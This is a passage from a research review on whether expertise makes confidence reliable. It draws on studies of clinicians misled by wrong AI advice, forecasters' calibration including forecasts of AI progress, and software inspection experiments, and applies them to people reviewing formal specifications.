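Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. They randomly assigned each resident to one of two versions of the survey, and a case with a correct estimate in one version had a wrong estimate in the other. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw mammograms with suggestions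 they believed came from a new AI product. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, had 259 Swedish doctors and medical students diagnose the same 21 eardrum images twice, first alone and then with made-up AI advice that was wrong for three of the images.

| Study | What the figures compare | Least experienced | Most experienced |
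|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Accuracy with correct and with wrong AI estimates | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Accuracy with correct and with wrong AI suggestions | 80% → 20% | 82% → 46% |
| Hedman and colleagues | Accuracy on three images, alone and with wrong AI advice | 35% → 17% | 56% → 36% |

Experienced clinicians ended up more accurate than novices in all three experiments, but only in the first were they almost unaffected by wrong advice. The errors in that advice were large, from 33 to 80 percentage points, and participants read a written description of the findings instead of interpreting an image. In the mammography experiment, the first ten suggestions were all correct, so participants had reason to trust the system before it began to make mistakes. A reviewer who has used a mostly reliable AI system for months is probably in a similar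 position, so the second row of the table is the more realistic guide for them.

Incorrect suggestions reduced the most experienced doctors' accuracy on the three images by 20 points, slightly more than in any other group, although Hedman and colleagues write that these doctors were not misled. The doctors started with more correct answers and lost about a third of them, while the students lost about half. That is still some protection, though three images are too few to measure it well.

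*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found a smaller difference, with wrong AI feedback reducing accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

### Rejecting advice and sharing its errors

Experts may also accept wrong advice less often only because they accept all advice less often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), when clinicians initially disagreed with an AI system, professors switched to its answer 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. When they rejected its answer, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases and senior residents in 14 of 30, and the published totals imply that junior residents were right in 8 of 48. Professors were better than junior residents at choosing when to reject the system, but most of their rejections were still mistakes.

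*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) tested doctors on Barrett's esophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI system's suggestion was also correct.

Clinicians who agree with a wrong AI prediction may have been wrong without it too, so agreement alone doesn't show that the AI persuaded them. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the AI prediction was wrong in 120 of them. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 cases. In 81 of those, they had also made a wrong diagnosis without AI. In the other 12, the AI led them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

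This is reassuring about automation bias but worrying for oversight. The pathologists would have been right about most of the 120 if their errors had been independent of the AI's. People and AI systems may find the same cases difficult, in which case a human check will miss many of the errors that most need catching.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied what makes wrong advice persuasive. They asked 46 dermatology physicians, nearly all past their residency, to answer questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. The physicians also judged whether each source supported the model's answer.

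With assistance, overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

Checking the sources was sensible, because on questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 66% when they did not. But the same check made the remaining errors harder to reject, because those errors seemed to have supporting evidence. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the ratings at random, though, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more willing to see support for the model's answer.

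Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT's recommendations was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did so. Physicians given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those given error-free ones. Because every participant had taken the training, the trial can't show whether it reduced the effect of the errors.

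### Whether confidence followed accuracy

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found the clearest advantage for experience. They asked residents to rate their confidence in the AI's estimates from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave correct estimates a median of 5 and wrong ones a median of 1, while early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3. A supervisor could have used the advanced residents' ratings to identify which estimates to distrust. However, the scale measured trust in the AI system, and a resident who distrusts the system for good reasons might still be too sure of their own answer.

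Other studies asked clinicians how confident they were in their own judgments, and AI often raised their confidence without making it a better indicator of whether they were right. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, asked six dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists to look for early tooth decay on X-rays. Without AI, all three groups were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. With AI, confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers narrowed among students and general dentists, while radiologists kept a clearer separation.

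The AI affected the radiologists' judgments despite their better resolution. The tool detected only 55% of the decayed surfaces, fewer than any of the groups found on their own. After the radiologists saw its markings, their detection rate fell from 78% to 70%. They also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Each group had six people, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

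In Hedman's study, confidence depended partly on how hard the images were. Before seeing any advice, participants rated their confidence at an average of 3.2 out of 6 for the three images on which the AI would be wrong, and 4.0 for the others. Wrong advice then reduced accuracy on the three images from 41% to 25%, but confidence stayed at 3.2. The participants seem to have known that the images were difficult, but not to have noticed that the advice had made their answers less accurate.

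AI can also change how sure people are without changing their answers. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) changed their classification of a mammogram in 9.7% of readings after seeing AI output, but changed their confidence in 19.2%, usually upward. No group looked at the images a second time without AI, so some of the increase may have come from the second look.

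By contrast, *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that when radiologists and an AI model supported each other, the average gap between confidence when right and confidence when wrong more than doubled, from 0.63 to 1.42. These figures combine the radiologists with the model, so it is unclear how much the radiologists themselves improved.

### Reflection and feedback

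Aiyer and colleagues report that neither unguided reflection nor educational courses seemed to improve clinicians' accuracy or calibration. In one study, explicitly asking clinicians to consider alternatives improved both, which makes sense if the problem is that they stop at the first plausible answer.

But people can list alternatives without taking them seriously. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students had to generate alternatives to their first diagnosis. They kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases, and when they changed it, they were as likely to give up a correct diagnosis as to correct a wrong one. They could often name an accurate alternative but seldom chose it.

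*An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation* reports a similarly disappointing result for people reading X-rays with AI. None of the 14 participants identified more cases correctly after using the checklist, and three identified fewer. Those three also became less confident, so their confidence at least changed in the same direction as their accuracy.

Feedback looks more promising. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch medical interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group received no feedback, another learned whether each diagnosis was right, and the third also learned why. All three groups then diagnosed 10 more X-rays without feedback. Confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy in the first group, 12% in the second and 19% in the third.

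Even after the fullest feedback, confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. The interns' diagnoses had also improved, so the researchers could not tell whether the interns had become better at judging their own answers or only at reading X-rays. The test came immediately after the training and used the same kind of image. Meyer and Singh warn that nobody knows whether feedback on one case helps with others, or whether it might make doctors so cautious that they order too many tests.

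### How far this applies to specifications

Doctors diagnose patients every day, yet the clinical results suggest that this practice isn't enough to make their confidence reliable. Formal-methods researchers seldom check specifications by hand, so these results are a reason to doubt that general experience with formal methods would make specification reviewers' confidence reliable.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to reviewers, because they work with different evidence than clinicians do. Friedman's cases often left out biopsies or scans that would have settled the diagnosis, and clinicians couldn't make up for them by reasoning. A specification reviewer has the whole formula, so expertise in formal methods could make confidence more reliable about what the formula permits, though not about what people want.

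Most of the clinical studies also used written cases or images with an established answer, which makes confidence easy to score but leaves out some of the difficulty of real work. Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper.

Doctors and specification reviewers are most alike in how little feedback they get. Many doctors never find out how a case ended, especially after referring a patient elsewhere. Aiyer and colleagues point out that clinicians may act as if hearing nothing meant the case went well.

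If reviewers practice on specifications with known faults, the dental study suggests including omissions among those faults. The AI tool mainly erred by leaving decay unmarked, and experienced radiologists then overlooked more decay themselves. A specification that never mentions the guards has the same kind of fault, and a reviewer who starts from an AI-written draft may be less likely to notice it than one who first writes down what the robot must avoid.

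## Forecasting records of experts and trained amateurs

Forecasters nearly always find out whether they were right, while many doctors never learn how a case ended. Forecasters also state their confidence as a probability, often hundreds of times, so researchers can measure their calibration directly. Forecasting shows how well calibrated people can become under favorable conditions, and whether experts then do better than others.

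### Rain and politics

In 1965, the US National Weather Service began issuing a chance of rain to the public nationwide. The program produced very large sets of forecasts that researchers could check in detail, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes these sets as unique to the field. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded that forecasters could give reliable (well-calibrated) probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures.

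*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports an average Brier score of 0.13 for the next-day rain forecasts. That score is hard to interpret without knowing how often it rains, because in a town where it rains on 10% of days, someone who forecasts "10%" every day scores 0.09.

Political experts did much worse in a long-term study that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. According to Moore and colleagues' summary, people forecasting outside their field were no less accurate than those who claimed expertise. The experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was over 20 points for experts making long-term forecasts within their field, but about 3 for people making short-term forecasts outside theirs.

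The two groups of forecasts also covered different lengths of time, so the difference can't all be attributed to expertise. Length alone can matter a good deal. Bickel, Floehr and Kim describe an analysis of about 169,000 rain forecasts from The Weather Channel, which were fairly well calibrated up to three days ahead and less reliable beyond that. The company's policy of artificially avoiding a 50% chance of rain contributed to this.

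Rain forecasters and political experts also worked under different conditions. Rain forecasters answer almost the same question every day and learn the next day whether it rained. Tetlock's experts had no incentives for accuracy, no training in using probabilities, little practice, and no prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting expert intuition hold for rain forecasting but not for long-range political forecasting.

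Political forecasts can be well calibrated. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports, of which 2,013 used words such as "likely" that the researchers could convert to probabilities. It found very good calibration, and the forecasts distinguished well between events that happened and those that did not. If anything, the forecasts were underconfident, though the degree depends on the probabilities assigned to the words.

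### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research. Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. A typical question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a given date. To keep the questions hard, IARPA tried to leave out events that were less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

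Forecasters assigned a probability to every possible outcome and could change it until the question closed. The project scored each day's forecast with the Brier score and showed people how they ranked. To measure overconfidence, Moore and colleagues took the outcome each person thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes occurred. On average, people were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by about 2 percentage points. The average in an earlier review of other studies was 9 points.

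The forecasters were worst calibrated at the top of the scale. They expressed complete certainty in about 8% of their forecasts, but only 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of the forecasts they made with 95% confidence. Very confident forecasts made soon after a question opened were especially unreliable.

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training covered probabilities and how often similar events had happened before, warned against overconfidence, and included a quiz with feedback on people's confidence.

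| | Average confidence | Forecasts that were right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training improved calibration mostly by making people less confident. Among those working alone, it lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised accuracy by 0.8 points, so lower confidence accounted for nearly two-thirds of the improvement.

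**Teamwork** mainly improved accuracy. Untrained teams were right 2.2 points more often than untrained individuals and were slightly more confident. They were less overconfident, but not significantly so. The team members were strangers who met only online, had no task except accuracy, and did not have to agree on an answer. Colleagues who approve each other's work have more reasons to withhold their doubts.

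Practice had no visible effect on calibration, which was about as good among people in their third year as among people in their first. However, the project moved its most accurate forecasters into a separate group of "superforecasters", and Moore and colleagues left that group out of the data for the second and third years. Removing them could hide some improvement among those who remained.

Selection of those top performers therefore can't explain the good overall calibration, but other kinds of selection might. The volunteers were unusually well educated, with 26% holding a doctorate, and many spent several hours a week on research. They could also choose their questions. Someone working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in the same condition, so they had reason to answer only when they expected to beat that median. A reviewer who has to assess every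 specification they receive can't skip the difficult ones.

Forecasters in the project rated their own expertise on each question they answered, but the ratings were not strongly related to accuracy, calibration or Brier score. In the second year, forecasters estimated which fifth they fell into among the people answering the same question. The average should have been 3, but it was 2.44, so forecasters underrated their expertise as a group, though they were slightly overconfident in their answers. In the experiment on Z, self-rated expertise predicted accuracy much better, perhaps because people find it easier to judge how well they know a notation than how well they can predict an election.

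Moore and colleagues suspect that regular scoring and feedback were crucial, but their experiment can't confirm this because everyone received both. People were also well calibrated from the start, before feedback could have taught them much.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress allow a more direct comparison between subject experts and skilled general forecasters. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 domain experts and superforecasters about AI and other possible threats to humanity. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers.

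Experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between any two groups.

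Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
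| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four outcomes clearly weren't independent, because faster progress in language models raised all of the scores together. The table shows one large misjudgment more than four separate ones, and a single misjudgment can't establish how well calibrated either group is. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

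The experts may also have done better on AI partly because experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field. The same tendency made climate technology experts less accurate than superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

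The institute's newer project, LEAP, has produced similar results for AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of superforecasters, the public, and experts including computer scientists and economists. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

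*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more of the panel's forecasts with events up to October 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who is on the panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. He compares selected forecasts and does not score the whole panel.

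AI experts have also made very large forecasting errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

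Forecasters did better over shorter periods and when they stuck to measured trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for five tests with the 2025 results. Two forecasts were about right and two were fairly close, but the one for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because forecasters didn't extend the existing trend.

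Some specialists erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, included numerical predictions that its authors later graded. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on those measures was about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, by Todd's figures.

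A good record on short-term questions also doesn't show whose long-term judgment to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. A reviewer's score on specifications that are easy to check might likewise not help settle a dispute about a novel system.

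### What calibration training improves

The Good Judgment Project's hour of training reduced overconfidence for the whole forecasting year, with no sign that the effect faded. It worked on subjects as different as papal elections and nuclear tests. But people kept answering questions in the same format and getting regular scores, so this is good evidence that the gain lasts during continued use and weaker evidence that it carries over to other kinds of tasks.

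Older laboratory studies tested whether the benefit of calibration training carries over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people up to 22 hour-long practice sessions after brief instruction. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern, so most of the extra practice was probably unnecessary. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

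*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether people could learn calibration just by watching an AI system express uncertainty. In the experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each, then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each. In the final phase, they judged new cells with no help or feedback.

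All three groups saw predictions from the same system, which was right about 94% of the time, but each group saw them in a different form. One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were underconfident because its developers had trained it to imitate people's probability judgments. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched the system's accuracy and were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

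Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error (the reliability term of the Brier score) fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' barely changed. Half of the cells were blasts, and answering "50%" every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The group's results imply a score of about 0.255 before seeing the AI, slightly worse than that baseline, and 0.223 afterward. The initial score was poor because the group's probabilities were too extreme, even though it sorted about 70% of the cells correctly.

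Those who had seen probabilities seem to have moved all of their answers toward 50% rather than learned which cells deserved more doubt. Their resolution rose a little, but not credibly more than in the other groups. An exploratory analysis that removed each person's general tendency toward extreme answers also found no sign that they had become better at assigning confidence to individual cells. Moving every answer toward 50% improves calibration but adds no resolution, as would happen if someone with reviewer B's record read every "90%" as 80%.

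Moving everyone toward caution would also harm people who are already too cautious, such as the anesthesiology residents who were underconfident by 17 points. The benefit depends on the match between the AI's certainty and the learner's starting point, and a reviewer's starting point is usually unknown. The experiment tested novices on one visual task in a single session, so it is also unknown whether the effect lasts or carries over to experts.

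The same paper casts doubt on whether feedback alone teaches calibration. It cites earlier studies in which neither learning the outcome of each judgment nor being scored on it improved calibration. In its own study, participants had 100 answers corrected in the first phase, but those who then saw only the AI's categories were still far too extreme at the end. Together with the lack of improvement over three years of forecasting, this suggests that a record of outcomes is less certain to change a reviewer's habits than to help the people who rely on that reviewer, who can use it to correct the reviewer's stated confidence.

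### When no outcome arrives

The comparison with validation is seriously limited because events show whether a forecast was right. IARPA wrote its questions so that the answer would be clear, usually within a year. But a wrongly approved specification may never cause a failure that anyone notices. Validation is also hardest when people have not fully worked out what they want, and the organizers of a forecasting tournament would reject a question that vague.

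In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters became both more confident and more accurate as each question's closing date approached, because news arrived and less time remained for surprises. They could also revise their forecasts as often as they liked. A robot's intended behavior does not become clearer just because a deadline is near, and a reviewer usually gives approval only once.

A theoretical result shows why missing outcomes are such a problem. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that people who learn every outcome before making their next judgment should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that feedback, people judging a set of events they have no reason to tell apart should expect good calibration only if they regard the events as independent.

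Specifications often fail this test. Suppose a reviewer approves 20 formulas that all depend on the same use of "until", and is 90% sure of having understood it. Giving each approval 90% confidence is reasonable, but if the formulas have no other faults, the reviewer will be right about all 20 or none of them, never 18. A forecaster with a similar misunderstanding could correct it when the first question resolved. A reviewer who misunderstood "until" may approve all 20 formulas without finding out, unless a system fails and someone traces the failure to the formula, or someone has included a specification with a known fault.

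## Experiments on code review, inspection and testing

Researchers who study software review give people a program with known faults, some of which they often planted themselves, and count how many each person finds. This lets them check a reviewer's judgment without waiting for the software to fail. The task resembles checking a specification, because a trained person reads something technical, looks for errors and decides when to stop. That decision depends on how many faults the reviewer thinks remain, and a few experiments have asked reviewers for that estimate.

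### Faults found and faults people felt they had found

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, tested 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers. The professionals wrote ground software for satellites at NASA and a contractor, and had ten years of experience on average. Each of them checked three short programs, which contained 7, 9 and 12 faults, using a different technique on each:

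- In code reading, they worked out from the source code what each part did and compared the result with the specification.
- In functional testing, they chose test inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing its code.
- In structural testing, they chose inputs that would execute every statement in the code, and saw the specification only afterward.

After each session, the professionals estimated what share of the program's faults they had found. On average, they estimated 75% but had found 50%. An error of that size matters when someone has to decide whether to keep looking. A person who found six faults in the 12-fault program and thought they were three-quarters of the total would expect two more, when six remained.

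The estimates were too high overall, but they correlated at 0.57 with the share of faults people actually found, so higher estimates usually went with better results. The estimates were more informative for some techniques than for others. The shares of faults in the table are approximate because they come from the published differences between techniques.

| | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
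|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the source code | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ran the program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Share of faults found | 60% | 50% | 39% |
| Correlation between estimate and result | 0.79 | Not significant | 0.57 |

These professionals mostly used functional testing at work, yet their estimates after using it were of little or no value to the researchers. With 32 estimates, the study could have missed a correlation of up to about 0.35, but that is still far below 0.79. Perhaps people who read code know which parts they didn't understand, while people who test it without reading it don't know which cases they missed. Basili and Selby didn't test this explanation.

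The more expert professionals found modestly more faults. The eight most expert, chosen by experience, education and their managers' opinions, found 5.0 faults per program, compared with 4.2 for the intermediate group and 3.9 for the juniors. Years of experience alone had a correlation of only 0.22 with the number of faults found. Basili and Selby compared the accuracy of estimates by technique but not by level of expertise, so their results don't show whether the more expert professionals were also better at estimating how much they had missed.

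Ten of the 34 faults in the study's four programs were omissions, meaning things a programmer had left out. Across students and professionals, code readers found about 56% of the omissions and 54% of the other faults. Structural testers found only 39% of the omissions, and 44% of them found none in a program that had some. People can evidently notice what is missing if they have a separate document that says what should be there, as the code readers did with the specification. Someone validating a specification that omits the guards has no such document, and the experiment deliberately excluded faults in the specifications.

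### Estimating how many faults remain

The high correlation for code readers prompted a follow-up at Bosch Telecom in Germany. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) examined whether an inspector's own estimate could be used to decide if code needs a second inspection. Thirty professional engineers each inspected one module alone, using a checklist of 27 questions. The modules came from Bosch systems in use, were 375 to 666 lines long, and contained 8 to 11 known defects. Afterward, the engineers estimated what percentage of the defects they had found.

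That percentage implies a total number of defects. If an engineer finds five defects and thinks this is half of them, the implied total is ten. If the module does have ten, the error is zero. If the engineer instead thinks five is two-thirds of them, the implied total is 7.5, which is 25% too low, and the engineer is overconfident.

The median error was zero, and half of the engineers' estimates were between 25% too low and 21% too high. That is much better than the 25-point overestimate at NASA, although the NASA average also covers two testing techniques that nobody used at Bosch. One engineer in four was still at least as overconfident as the person in the example who claimed two-thirds. El Emam and colleagues consider their finding consistent with the earlier one, but a correlation of 0.79 doesn't show that code readers' estimates were right on average.

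Experience with the programming language or the type of software had no significant relationship with the error. The test could easily have missed one, because it relied on self-ratings from 30 people and used signed errors, which show whether people tend to guess too high or too low. If experienced engineers were closer to the truth in both directions, the test might not have detected it. The worst estimate came from an engineer who usually worked on a different platform and had found a much larger share than they thought. Unfamiliarity made that engineer too cautious rather than overconfident, as one might fear.

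El Emam and colleagues conclude that the estimates are good enough to use, because decisions based on them were almost never worse than Bosch's usual practice of not reinspecting, and were far better when the quality standard was strict. This comparison makes the estimates look more useful than they are. Under a very strict standard, nearly every module needs another inspection, so always reinspecting would also have been far better than the usual practice.

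The engineers' answers also had no consequences. El Emam and colleagues warn that at work, a team behind schedule may exaggerate how much it has found to get its code through. They suggest holding people accountable for their estimates, citing research that associated accountability with more accurate estimates of software costs.

Another way to estimate what is left doesn't ask anyone how well they did. Capture-recapture comes from biology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. For two reviewers working separately,

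estimated total = (faults found by the first × faults found by the second) / faults found by both

If one reviewer finds six faults, the other finds five, and three are the same, the estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10. Together they have found eight, so about two remain.

The formula assumes that the reviewers' chances of finding a fault are independent. If the code also contained ten faults that neither of them could see, they would still find the same eight, and the estimate would still be 10 when the true number is 20. This could be a serious problem with formal specifications, because people trained in Z tended to make the same mistakes as each other.

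### Judging which technique worked

In *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness* (2024), Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues taught code reading and two kinds of testing to final-year computer science students in Madrid. Each student then applied each technique to a different C program, which had a little over 200 lines and nearly always seven planted faults. At the end, the students only had to say which technique had helped them detect the most defects.

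Of the 23 students who answered, 11 named the wrong technique, which had found on average 31 percentage points fewer of the faults than their best one. In a second experiment the following year, 19 of 37 were wrong, and the average gap was 25 points. About half of the students were right each time. If they had guessed, about a third would have been right, or somewhat more because ties counted as correct. Agreement between belief and result, corrected for chance, was low in both years (kappa of 0.25 and 0.19, where 1 is perfect), and neither figure was clearly above zero.

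Most of the mistakes in the second experiment were small. Each program had six faults, so each fault accounted for 17 percentage points, and 13 of the 19 students who were wrong picked a technique that had found just one fault fewer than their best. The other six were off by two or three. It would be unfair to judge someone harshly for misremembering whether they found three faults or four, but these students only had to compare their own results, which is easier than guessing how many faults are still hidden, as a real reviewer must.

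In both years the students' beliefs were closest to the truth for code reading, as the professionals' estimates had been at NASA. Vegas and colleagues suggest that readers could remember how many faults they had reported, while in the first year the testers had only written test cases and then run a set supplied by the researchers. So in the second year the students ran their own tests. Their beliefs about testing didn't improve, but the researchers had also changed the faults, which makes the two years hard to compare. Vegas and colleagues think the students may have been judging how well they had applied each technique. Even a carefully applied technique can find few faults if it is poor at exposing the ones in the program.

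### What running the code and asking colleagues add

Participants in the STL experiments had to imagine what a formula allowed, without software to search for a losing plan. Code reviewers can run the program and watch what it does. This should be a large advantage, but people can fail to run a test that exposes the fault, or fail to notice the fault when a test exposes it.

At NASA, the professionals' tests made 62% of the faults visible in the program's output. The professionals noticed 70% of these visible faults, or about 43% of all faults, even though they had a specification to compare the output against. People who read the code without running it found more faults.

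Beginners overlook far more of the defects that tests expose. In *Efectividad de técnicas de prueba de software aplicadas por sujetos novicios* (2015), an experiment with first-year students, tests exposed 16% to 21% of the defects but the students noticed only 4% to 5%, roughly a quarter of those exposed. The first group of students that Basili and Selby tested, who had less than two years of professional experience on average, noticed 71% of the visible faults, about the same as the professionals. The programs differed between studies, but the pattern resembles the one for Z, where people improved a lot as they became proficient but not measurably after that.

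A tool can also give a reassuring number that means little. The NASA testers executed 97% of the programs' statements on average, and their coverage was unrelated to how many faults they found. Nearly everyone had high coverage, so the data could hardly have shown a relationship. Even so, seeing 97% coverage would not have justified feeling 75% sure of having found every fault.

For specifications, the nearest equivalent to running code is the plan-generating software that Hurley and colleagues suggested. These results suggest that it would raise accuracy less than one might hope, and that reviewers might still judge how many errors remain as poorly as the functional testers did.

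The STL participants also worked without colleagues. One experiment on real inspections randomly varied team size between one, two and four reviewers, drawn from a pool of 11 experienced developers, and found no significant effect on the share of defects detected. Talking to others may have more effect on confidence, but it can make confidence less accurate. El Emam and colleagues point out that inspectors will probably lower their estimates if their colleagues find many new defects and raise them if their colleagues find few. A higher estimate is justified if the colleagues are good at finding other kinds of defect, but not if they all tend to miss the same ones. The Bosch engineers made their estimates before meeting with colleagues, so the size of this effect is unknown.

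### Experience and security faults

Security faults are a harder test, because the program usually does everything required but also does something it shouldn't. A specification that allows a losing plan has the same kind of problem.

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some of the difference between them therefore probably came from how readily they reported a problem, rather than how well they could tell good code from bad. An employer who counts only the real faults found will overrate reviewers who report problems more readily.

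In a later online experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. Some who missed the fault found it when they looked again after the researchers told them what to look for. Many still couldn't find it unless the code made a familiar kind of attack obvious. How often people reviewed code, and how much they thought about security when writing it, seemed to affect whether they found the fault.

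The most relevant experience may be narrower still. An analysis of Google's Chromium browser project found that files were less likely to contain vulnerabilities if their reviewers had previously helped fix one. Files with more reviewers tended to have more vulnerabilities, even after adjusting for file size, possibly because risky files attract more attention. These are correlations, but they fit the suspicion that someone who has dealt with a bad specification would be a better reviewer than someone who has written many good ones.

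### AI-written code and the feeling of speed

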